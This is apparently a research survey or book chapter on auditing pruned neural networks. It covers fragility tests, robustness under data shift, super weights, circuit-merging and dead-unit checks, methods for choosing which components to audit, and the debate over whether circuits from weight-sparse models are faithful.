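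An auditor who wants to reuse a finding about a particular head should repeat the original measurement in the pruned network, even if the loss is unchanged. Direct logit attribution needs only one pass through the prompts in each network. If the head's contribution has shrunk or changed sign, path patching can help show whether the head itself has changed or is receiving different information from earlier layers.

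## Detecting fragile or collapsed structure behind a good loss

A pruned network can have a good held-out loss and still be fragile or have a collapsed structure. A fragile network performs well undisturbed, but its performance drops much more than the dense network's under a small internal disturbance or a shift in the data. In a collapsed structure, internal parts have gone dead, merged or lost their distinct roles. Either problem can occur without the other. A network whose heads all keep their old roles may be fragile because it has no spare capacity left, and a network with many dead neurons may be robust if those neurons were never needed.

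To test for fragility, an auditor disturbs the dense and pruned networks in the same way and compares the damage. If $S$ is a random set containing a fraction $p$ of the components, the average damage is

$$F(p) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[L(M_{\setminus S})\big] - L(M),$$

and the pruned network is fragile if its $F(p)$ is much higher than the dense network's. Collapse takes several forms, so it needs several checks: how many neurons never respond, how many weights each layer has left, and whether the parts used for different tasks overlap more than they did before pruning.

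### A vision transformer that breaks more easily

The clearest evidence of fragility comes from Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang pruned individual weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes, then trained the remaining weights for two more epochs, using the correct labels for some versions and distillation from the dense (unpruned) model for others. Zhang also gave the dense model the same extra training on labels, as a control to separate the effects of pruning from those of the extra training.

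The dense model classified 83.7% of the validation images correctly, and the control, which was fine-tuned but not pruned, classified 81.6% correctly. At 70% sparsity, after retraining on labels, accuracy was 80.4% with Wanda and 80.3% with magnitude pruning. The control's drop from the dense model was nearly two thirds as large as the drop in these pruned models. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell to 61.5% with Wanda and 55.2% with magnitude pruning.

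Zhang then replaced a random 10% of each model's nodes with their average values. The 74,160 nodes include the MLP neurons, the query, key and value of each attention head, and the outputs of the attention, MLP and LayerNorm steps. The last column below shows what share of its own accuracy each model kept, averaged over three random draws.

| Model | Predictions agreeing with dense | KL divergence from dense | Mean confidence | Accuracy kept |
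|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 0 | 0.78 | 76% |
| Dense, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Wanda 70%, distilled | 90.7% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Wanda 70%, labels | 87.8% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Magnitude 70%, labels | 88.5% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Wanda 90%, distilled | 67.0% | 1.03 | 0.52 | 1% |
| Wanda 90%, labels | 65.1% | 1.46 | 0.59 | 2% |

The disturbance lowers accuracy from about 84% to 64% in the dense model and from about 80% to 40% in the Wanda model retrained on labels. Extra training can't explain the difference, because the fine-tuned control is almost as robust as the dense model.

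At 70% sparsity, the distilled model's output probabilities are much closer to the dense model's than the control's are, and it is about as confident as the dense model. But it keeps 55% of its accuracy, while the control keeps 74%. Neither accuracy nor a full comparison of output probabilities would have revealed this problem.

Ten percent of all nodes is a large disturbance, though, and Zhang reports the fraction at which the dense and 70%-sparse models differ most. No fixed score marks a network as fragile, so an auditor also needs the dense original for comparison. The dense DeiT-B, an older model of the same family, kept only 58% of its accuracy, hardly more than the pruned versions of DeiT-III. DeiT-B's own pruned versions kept 35% at 70% sparsity and 7% at 90%.

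The pruned models also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels from the image in random order. The fine-tuned control still gave its original prediction an average probability of 0.385, compared with 0.317 for the 70%-sparse Wanda model with the same training, although both had similar confidence in intact images. This can mislead someone judging attribution maps, which mark the pixels behind a prediction. A map scores well on a common test if deleting its top pixels quickly lowers the model's confidence. The pruned models' maps scored better on this test, but the models' confidence fell faster whichever pixels Zhang deleted.

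The fragility may arise because a sum with fewer terms averages out less of the disturbance. If a neuron adds $n$ equal inputs and each drops out independently with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the sum relative to its mean is $\sqrt{p/((1-p)n)}$. With $p = 0.1$, this is 1.2% for 768 inputs, 2.2% for the 230 that remain at 70% sparsity, and 3.8% for the 77 at 90%. Real inputs are neither equal nor independent, and Zhang did not test this explanation.

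### Random ablation as a baseline for importance scores

If a pruned network is fragile, ablating almost any component does more damage than it did before pruning. A head's ablation importance can therefore rise even though its share of the computation has not changed. This makes it harder to tell which heads the network relies on more after pruning by comparing dense and pruned scores.

Suppose that removing one head costs 0.02 nats in the dense network and 0.05 nats in the pruned one, while removing a random head costs 0.01 and 0.03 nats on average. Dividing by the random baseline,

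$$\frac{I_i}{\bar I_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.02}{0.01} = 2.0 \ \text{(dense)}, \qquad \frac{0.05}{0.03} \approx 1.7 \ \text{(pruned)}.$$

The head's raw ablation score has more than doubled, but the head matters slightly less relative to a typical head. Comparing raw ablation scores between dense and pruned networks therefore requires a random-ablation baseline for each network.

The random components should be of the same kind as the one under test and have the same replacement value. If the test is on a set of heads, each random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the tested set. If random heads have almost no effect, the ratio becomes unstable, and it is safer to report the share of random heads that score lower. An auditor who only needs to rank the pruned network's heads can use the raw scores, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change their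 order.

### Shifted data

Nobody switches off a tenth of a network's nodes in ordinary use, but deployed networks do meet unfamiliar data. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, studied this with image classifiers that they pruned and retrained repeatedly. They defined a network's prune potential as the highest sparsity at which the loss stays within a margin $\delta$ of the dense network's:

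$$P(\mathcal{D}) = \max\big\{\text{sparsity} : L_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{pruned}) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{dense}) \le \delta\big\}.$$

The value depends on the data $\mathcal{D}$. Liebenwein and colleagues used classification error as the loss, with a margin of half a percentage point, and compared ordinary test images with versions altered by noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions.

| Network, pruned by weight magnitude | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
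|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

Judged by performance on ordinary held-out images, VGG16 and WRN16-8 seem equally easy to prune. On corrupted images, WRN16-8 can still lose almost as many weights, but VGG16 can't.

Prune potential can make a modest problem look severe, because an extra error of just over half a point counts as failure. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured excess error, the rise in a network's error when it is tested on corrupted images instead of ordinary ones. In ResNet20, the excess error of the pruned versions was up to 2 or 3 points higher than the dense network's. This loss of robustness is real, but much smaller than one would expect from the 18-point fall in prune potential.

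A network can become less robust after pruning while still relying on much the same evidence. When images were reduced to the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network, its pruned versions still classified them confidently, but a separately trained network of the same design did not.

Retraining on corrupted images recovered much of the robustness. With nine kinds of corruption mixed into the training images, ResNet20 could again lose about 85% of its weights without much damage to its performance on images with those corruptions. Its prune potential was still much lower on some corruptions left out of training, even though they were of the same broad types (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Retraining seems to protect a network mainly against the shifts its engineers anticipated.

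For a language model, the corresponding test uses text unlike anything in the calibration or recovery data. Jha's pruned mixture-of-experts model, for example, predicted code almost as well as before but became much worse on general chat. Unfamiliar text also raises a dense model's loss, so an auditor should run both models on the same text and measure how much more the pruned model's loss rises.

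### Single weights that a network cannot lose

Random ablation measures average fragility and can miss cases where the network depends on a single weight. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one normalization weight in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 by ten raised perplexity to 4,363. Changing the weight for the same dimension in layer 0 had no effect on the output.

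In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the term "super weights" for individual parameters whose removal could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. They found them in a single pass through the model by looking for the rare, very large activations that these weights cause.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models whose super weights Yu and colleagues had already located. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test, where guessing scores about 25%, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In this case, the damage was clear from perplexity but looked moderate on a task benchmark.

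Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest-magnitude weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not equally important in every language model. But they chose these weights by magnitude instead of by looking for activation spikes, so the result shows that large weights are not always crucial. The models may still have super weights elsewhere.

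Later work describes a similar concentration of importance in larger units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a few neurons can cripple a language model, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of experts with a pivotal role.

A pruned model with normal perplexity and no recovery training almost certainly still has its super weights, because removing one does obvious damage. But its loss does not show that it depends on them. Removing random weights does not show this either, since a random draw is very unlikely to hit one weight among billions. Searching for activation spikes is a better test and takes little compute. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried. An auditor who then ablates the neurons involved should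 use zero ablation, since mean ablation may leave a nearly constant spike in place.

Super weights also turned out to be poor choices for training. Training only the 4,096 weights of largest magnitude in OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on the science test from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the largest ones raised it to 64.2%. A weight's high importance score therefore does not mean that adjusting it would repair a damaged model.

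### Whether circuits merge

Pruning might also have collapsed structure in Zhang's fragile models by forcing different classes to share the same parts. Zhang looked for this in class circuits. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the model's yes-or-no decision about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator, when every other node is set to its average.

To find a small circuit, Zhang gave each node $i$ a score $m_i$, kept the nodes with positive scores, and minimised

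$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x),\,y(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(m_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the circuit's decision and the target $y(x)$, where $z^m(x)$ contains the logits of the class and its strongest rival. In the second term, the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the scores into a smooth count of the nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node.

Zhang used the full model's decision as the target, because a circuit trained to match the correct labels can learn a rule the model doesn't use. Zhang also searched for circuits that labelled images of one class as an unrelated class, and found some that did so with 92.9% accuracy on new images.

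LayerNorm causes another problem because removing nodes makes it magnify the remaining ones, as in self-repair. Zhang prevented this by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it does in the full model. Without this limit, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense model's.

Circuits also have to be equally faithful before their sizes mean anything, since a circuit can always shrink by reproducing its model less well. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa,

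$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model predicts "alligator" for 5% of images. A circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa that any model's circuit reached and trimmed all the circuits to that level. The dense alligator circuit shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes this way.

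At matched fidelity, circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the Wanda-pruned models. In a separate comparison with the control, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% sparsity added another 0.58. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

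The 70%-sparse network was fragile, but its class circuits had not merged, so it did not show this form of collapse. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 2.66% of all nodes in the dense model and 2.90% in the Wanda model retrained on labels. Relative to circuit size, the shared part was about the same in both. At 90% sparsity it was about 11% larger relative to circuit size, but accuracy had already fallen by about 20 points.

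Fragility may have affected the circuit sizes, because mean ablation does more damage in the pruned models. On 20 classes, Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their values on other images rather than their means. The distilled 70%-sparse model still had larger circuits than the dense one, but at 90% sparsity the difference was no longer clear. Fragility can't be the only cause. At 70% sparsity, the Wanda-pruned and magnitude-pruned models kept the same share of accuracy under random ablation, but magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points and Wanda by 0.82.

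The fine-tuned control also prevents a false report that pruning made individual neurons lose their roles. Zhang scored how well the neurons most important to a class separated its images from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.853 in the dense model, 0.791 in the Wanda model at 70% sparsity, and 0.773 in the control, which kept all its weights. The extra training caused the fall from the dense model's score, and the pruned model's neurons were slightly more selective than the control's.

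### Restoring the deleted weights

A full model may not depend on a circuit that can reproduce its decision. To test this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% in one step, without recovery training. For each class, Zhang then restored only the deleted weights that connected two nodes of that class's circuit in the dense model, and measured how much of the lost log-probability returned.

Restoring the pruned weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over 100 classes. The restored weights were about 4% of the weights in the network's blocks. Restoring a similar number of weights in other classes' circuits, between random nodes, or outside the circuit but with matching pruning scores undid at most 42%. Pruning had reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought it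 back to 92%.

Choosing weights to restore by their importance to the class worked less well. The best of five importance scores undid about 65% of the damage. With two scores based on the pruned model's gradients, restoring the chosen weights made the model predict the class for most other images too. A restoration test therefore has to include inputs where the behaviour should not appear.

These results support using dense circuits to locate pruning damage, but they don't show that a network still relies on the same circuits after recovery training. Recovery training changes the surviving weights, so restoring the deleted weights to their old values might even do harm. The test suits an auditor who has the dense original and a pruned version saved before recovery training. If restoring a refusal circuit's deleted weights brings refusals back, for example, the auditor has good evidence that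 pruning weakened refusal by damaging that circuit.

### Dead units

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) reports an "interpretability collapse" in which 34.4% of units went dead on one set of simple images and 62.7% on another, while overall measures of quality stayed stable. After 100 more epochs of training, the figures were 34.7% and 59.8%.

But they attached sparse autoencoders to an image-compressing network instead of pruning its weights, and gradually reduced how many of an autoencoder's 8,192 units could be active at once, from 500 to 50. The average unit could then be active on at most 0.6% of images, down from 6.1%. Some units were bound to become rarely active or silent under that limit, which is little evidence about the neurons of a pruned network.

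The evidence that performance held is also incomplete. Roy and colleagues describe the image reconstruction error as stable throughout, but they give values only for the final setting of 50 units. These show that repeated runs ended with similar errors, not that the error stayed the same as units died. If the reconstruction bypassed the autoencoders, which served as probes, dead units could not have affected it. The paper also gives two counts of specialised units for the first image set at the final setting, 1,188 and 328, so its claim that units lost their roles there is hard to assess.

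Zhang's autoencoders show why such counts can mislead. An autoencoder's dead features depend on how well its size and training suit the data, so they can't be used to measure dead neurons. In the autoencoder trained on the dense model, 85.9% of the features were dead, compared with 75.5% for the fine-tuned control and 68.3% for the Wanda model at 70% sparsity. If these were dead neurons, pruning would appear to have reduced their number.

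An auditor should count dead neurons directly, in both the dense and the pruned network. If a neuron's output can be exactly zero, the auditor can measure the share of tokens on which it is active. Many language models use activation functions that rarely give exactly zero, so in those models a better sign of a dead neuron is an output that hardly varies. Such a neuron still adds a constant, which later layers may depend on. A neuron can also be active but have no effect because pruning has deleted all its output weights.

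The sample has to be large enough to catch neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but only about a 2% chance in a sample of 400,000. If it is labelled dead too soon, the audit could miss a rare but important behaviour.

### Collapse that performance does reveal

In some networks, collapse and poor performance appear together. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) pruned a small image network into ten overlapping subnetworks, one for each image class. They measured the overlap between any two subnetworks using Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one.

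Most subnetworks stayed accurate and distinct up to 70% or 80% sparsity. Beyond that, their overlap rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. By chance alone, overlap should fall as sparsity increases. If two masks each keep a random fraction $d$ of the weights, their expected overlap is about $d/(2-d)$, or 0.33 at 50% sparsity and 0.05 at 90%. A rise at high sparsity therefore suggests that the subnetworks are merging.

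Stefański and colleagues recommend this overlap as a warning that needs no labelled data, because it rose before accuracy fell or at the same time. But if the two change together, overlap adds little to an accuracy test. The evidence from their image-reconstruction experiments is less consistent, as they describe overlap falling towards zero as quality collapses in one passage and rising in another. Early layers overlap heavily even in healthy networks (0.86 on average, compared with 0.31 in deep layers), so overlap should be compared layer by layer.

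Most pruned language models have a single mask, so there are no separate subnetworks to compare. An auditor could instead compare the circuits the model uses for different tasks, as Zhang did with classes.

In the most drastic kind of collapse, a pruning rule deletes every weight in one layer although it could still delete weights elsewhere. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) call this layer collapse in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. They studied networks pruned before training, where an empty layer can block the signal and make the network untrainable. Accuracy then drops suddenly, so anyone testing the network would notice.

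Which layer empties first depends on the rule. Random pruning first empties the layer with the fewest weights, magnitude pruning the widest layers, and gradient-based rules the layer with the most weights. Tanaka and colleagues explain the last pattern with a conservation law. For a weight $\theta$ and a function $\mathcal{R}$ of the network's output, such as the loss, they define the score

$$s(\theta) = \theta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{R}}{\partial\theta}.$$

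In a simple network with ReLU-like activations and no bias terms, these scores add up to the same total in every layer. A layer's average score is therefore inversely proportional to its size.

If one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 10, and each has a total score of 1, their average scores are 0.001 and 0.1. If scores vary little within each layer, a single round that keeps only ten weights deletes the entire large layer. Pruning in small rounds and rescoring after each one avoids this, because the surviving weights share the layer's total. When the large layer has 100 weights left, the ratio of its average score to the small layer's is ten times what it was at the start, and the averages are equal once both layers have ten weights. Tanaka and colleagues prove that repeated scoring avoids layer collapse if the scores are always positive.

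In a transformer, the loss may not reveal that a block has lost all its weights, because the residual stream still passes through. Recovery training may then adapt the other blocks until the loss looks acceptable. Auditors should therefore count the surviving weights in every layer, which needs no test data. Wanda can't empty a layer, because it removes the same fraction of the weights feeding each output. Magnitude pruning across a whole network can empty one, and similarly uneven pruning may have caused the inverted name circuit in GPT-2.

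## Choosing which components to audit

An auditor with time to examine twenty heads out of a thousand can choose them quickly by ranking all the heads by how much the held-out loss rises when each one is removed. This ranking leaves out heads that matter only for a rare behaviour and heads that compensate for each other's removal. A few extra tests can catch many of both. These tests mostly use computing time and take much less effort than the examination itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

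### From measurements to a short list

The auditor starts by naming a behaviour of concern that is narrow enough to test, such as "refuses requests for malware, even when they include text designed to overcome refusals". "Safety" is too broad. The auditor then writes inputs that should trigger the behaviour and similar inputs that should not.

Patching between matched pairs of inputs can miss part of a mechanism. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a model must track whether a variable was created as a set or as a string. Both inputs in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Varying several details across the inputs, and ablating components as well as patching them, reduces this risk.

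Next, the auditor ablates each component in the pruned network and records the change in loss on general text and on the inputs for the behaviour. The auditor should keep these scores in separate lists, because an average weighted by frequency would again hide the rare behaviour. On the behaviour's list, the size of the change matters more than its sign. For example, a head that pushes the model towards complying with dangerous requests would have a negative score on refusals, because the model refuses more reliably without it, and the auditor would want to examine that head.

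Scores from the dense network can't replace measurements of the pruned network, because a head can remain after pruning but have the opposite effect, as the name-mover heads did in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's inverted circuit.

Ablating every neuron individually may take too long, so the auditor can begin with a gradient estimate. *AtP* (2024) studies attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, and describes two ways it misses important components. Gradients give a poor estimate when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one position, and large positive and negative effects can cancel. The paper corrects for both problems, then checks for components it still misses by setting aside those with high scores and patching random subsets of the rest.

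Auditors can reserve more precise estimates for doubtful cases. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies a second-order correction only to components that a reliability check flags. The check flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting those components lowered the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%, respectively. Most of the error remained, so the correction doesn't replace direct ablation.

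Joint ablation can then reveal low-scoring components that can substitute for each other. If each test removes a random tenth of the low-scoring heads, it has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of removing both heads in a given pair, so 299 tests give a 95% chance of removing that pair together at least once. The same chance for a given trio takes 2,995 tests. If one test raises the loss far more than the others, the auditor puts its heads back one at a time. When either of two heads is enough for a task, putting back either one brings the loss back down, which identifies them both.

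This works only if the pair's effect stands out from the damage that the other removed heads cause. A fragile network may need smaller groups, which take more tests. With a twentieth of the heads in each group, a given pair takes about 1,200 tests.

The auditor should compare any promising head or group with random ones of the same kind and size, and repeat the ablation with a different replacement value. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their software therefore reports several different checks instead of a single score.

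Perhaps a tenth of the short list should be low-scoring components chosen at random, as a weak check on the selection procedure. If half of all low scorers deserved attention, two random choices would have a 75% chance of including at least one of them. But if only 5% did, it would take 59 random choices to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The table gives rough costs at the speed Gong and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU. The stopping rules are rules of thumb.

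| Step | Cost for 1,024 heads | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Build inputs for the behaviour | Auditor's time | Two halves of the inputs give nearly the same top heads |
| Score heads on those inputs | 3 minutes for 48 prompts | More prompts no longer change the top of the list |
| Score heads on general text | 30 minutes for 480 prompts | More text no longer changes the top of the list |
| Ablate random groups of low scorers | 1 minute for 300 groups, or 9 minutes for 3,000, on 48 prompts | A given pair, or a given trio, has had a 95% chance of appearing |
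| Compare with random ablation | 18 seconds for 100 random sets on 48 prompts | The candidate clearly exceeds nearly all the random sets, or clearly does not |
| Examine the chosen heads | Perhaps a day each | The places run out |
| Examine random low scorers | Perhaps a day each | The reserved places run out; if one head proves important, draw more |

The audit report should list the behaviours tested, the components left out and their scores, the size of the groups ablated, and the number of randomly chosen low-scoring components examined. Otherwise, a reader could take a head's absence from the report as evidence that it is harmless.

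### A budget of four

Suppose a pruned network has seven components and the auditor can examine four. One behaviour of concern depends only on component F.

| Component | Rise in general loss when ablated | Rise on the behaviour | Chosen by loss alone | Chosen by the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | No |
| G | 0.01 | 0 | Yes | No |
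| F | 0.0001 | 4 | No | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| E | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

Ablating D and E together raises the general loss by 0.40 nats.

The top four components by loss alone are A, B, C and G. F ranks fifth, although removing it would almost eliminate the behaviour. F's two scores are consistent with the behaviour involving one token in 40,000, since 4 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0001.

F comes first on the behaviour's list, so the auditor gives it a place. The auditor then ablates the four components with the lowest general scores, D, E, F and G, together. Their separate scores add up to 0.0101 nats, but the loss rises by 0.4101. Restoring either D or E brings the rise down to 0.0101, while restoring F or G hardly helps. D and E therefore each compensate when the other is missing, and as a pair they matter more than A. The auditor gives them two places and A the last one. This took 19 ablation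 runs instead of 7.

The drawback is that nobody audits B, C or G. If their effects are additive, removing all three would raise the general loss by 0.16 nats, and B alone has a thousand times F's effect on general text. An auditor concerned mainly with everyday predictions might reasonably prefer B to F. D and E also take up two places in the audit, though they may do the same job. If the auditor examines D and then finds that E works in the same way, they could give E's place to B.

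An audit of only four components also leaves no room for a low-scoring one chosen at random. If the network has another dangerous behaviour that the auditor didn't name, the procedure is no more likely than the loss ranking to find a component that matters only for that behaviour.

### Letting a loss target choose the set

Instead of ranking components, an auditor could search for the smallest set that performs well without the rest. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, state this goal formally. With $M_K$ for the network when everything outside the set $K$ is ablated, and $L_b$ for the loss on inputs that exercise one behaviour, the search looks for

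$$K^* = \arg\min_K |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_b(M_K) \le L_b(M) + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rise in loss the auditor will accept. This avoids some problems of ranking. It uses the behaviour's own inputs, so a component like F would be kept. It also ablates components together, so it can't discard both members of a pair like D and E if the behaviour needs one of them. But the smallest set contains only one of the two, and the auditor never learns about the other.

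Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a version of this method with a fixed target loss. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Unlike ordinary pruning, which removes weights after training, this method makes the network learn under the constraint.

They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Their units, called nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. The search gives each node an adjustable score and keeps those with positive scores. It adjusts the scores to reduce

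$$L_b + c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ is a penalty for each one. The other nodes stay fixed at their average values over the training text. Finally, the search finds the number of nodes that just reaches the target, usually 0.15 nats. That is the loss of a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.86.

Circuits in the weight-sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. So two networks can predict text about equally well but use very different numbers of connections for the same task.

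Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. The circuit that handles quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, then copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues have evidence besides low loss that these circuits reflect the full models. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell sharply. They also used one circuit to predict a failure in the full model. That circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did make more mistakes on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

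The method takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune its settings, and they estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits before measuring the loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. An auditor could run the search on an ordinary pruned network, but would probably find larger circuits.

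Relying on low loss can also lead to a simpler account than the true one. In the bracket-counting circuit, a later attention layer amplifies a signal from an earlier one. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, removing the later layer's contribution and strengthening the earlier layer to compensate. They checked that a similar replacement did little damage to the full model, but someone auditing only the simplified circuit would not see the later layer.

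### Drori's objection

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) argues that a search of this kind can construct a circuit that the original model doesn't use. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the search on three language tasks. The main result, that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than the dense model, held on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the three weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

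He then tested whether the circuits worked as the original models did, starting with a nonsense task. The real task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

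The pruned circuits also work differently from the original model. When the original model chooses a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned version the same head attends equally to every word. The pruned version still succeeds because the search kept only channels that respond to names, so the other words add almost nothing. Some nodes also changed roles. One classifies sentences as questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence is a question.

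The most serious failure appeared on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him", matching the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these sentences by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to that of the second name. Of the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15, many produced circuits that gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The original model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

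LayerNorm magnifies whatever remains after a removal, which may explain part of this. When Drori held LayerNorm's divisors at their values in the original model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They also worked better on same-gender sentences in one model, but worse in another.

Drori's circuits are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. He set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while they replaced them with their average values. He acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. His results show that a low loss and a readable circuit are not enough to establish which components matter, but they don't show how often the published circuits have the same faults.

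Drori also took the 20 nodes whose ablation raised the task loss most and counted how many appeared in each circuit. All the circuits he checked missed many of them. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, and he suspects that they only keep the network's activity within its normal range. An auditor who finds such a disagreement should check whether the missing nodes carry information about the task before deciding that the circuit or the ablation ranking is wrong.

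### The replies and a stricter test

One reply to Drori, apparently from a member of Gao's team, welcomed the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour. The commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since the team had generally found the opposite.

Another commenter compared finding the nonsense circuit to finding a usable screw among enough random pieces of metal, which would not prove that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. The commenter also suggested that Drori's worry was just the lottery-ticket hypothesis, but accepted a correction that lottery tickets are trained after selection, whereas Drori had cited masks that work on random, untrained weights. The screw comparison is still somewhat persuasive, because the nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one. An auditor could run a nonsense version of every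 task as a control and distrust any circuit that isn't clearly smaller than the control's.

A third reply, from a researcher working on a related method, explained that, in general, a search that can ablate many nodes at once can choose important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and two nodes outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3. Ablating both leaves the lead at 2 and the loss at 0.13 nats, so both appear unnecessary. Ablating only the first changes the lead to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31 nats.

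The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. A set $K$ then passes only if

$$\max_{S \cap K = \varnothing} L_b(M_{\setminus S}) \le L_b(M) + \epsilon,$$

where $S$ can be any group of nodes outside $K$. The ordinary search tests only the case where $S$ contains all of them. The adversary has to use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each one.

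*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers divided its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces and searched for the pieces behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An adversarial search kept 150 pieces. Searches without an adversary kept far fewer, and their circuits often looked readable. But those circuits were frequently much more accurate than the model, with nearly perfect scores, so they can't have been reproducing its normal computation.

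The adversarial circuit isn't fully faithful either. On its own, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, but adversarially chosen ablations lower that to 0.443. The result also depends on how long the adversarial search runs. For the whole set of pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so an auditor has to decide how strong an adversary to use and report that choice.

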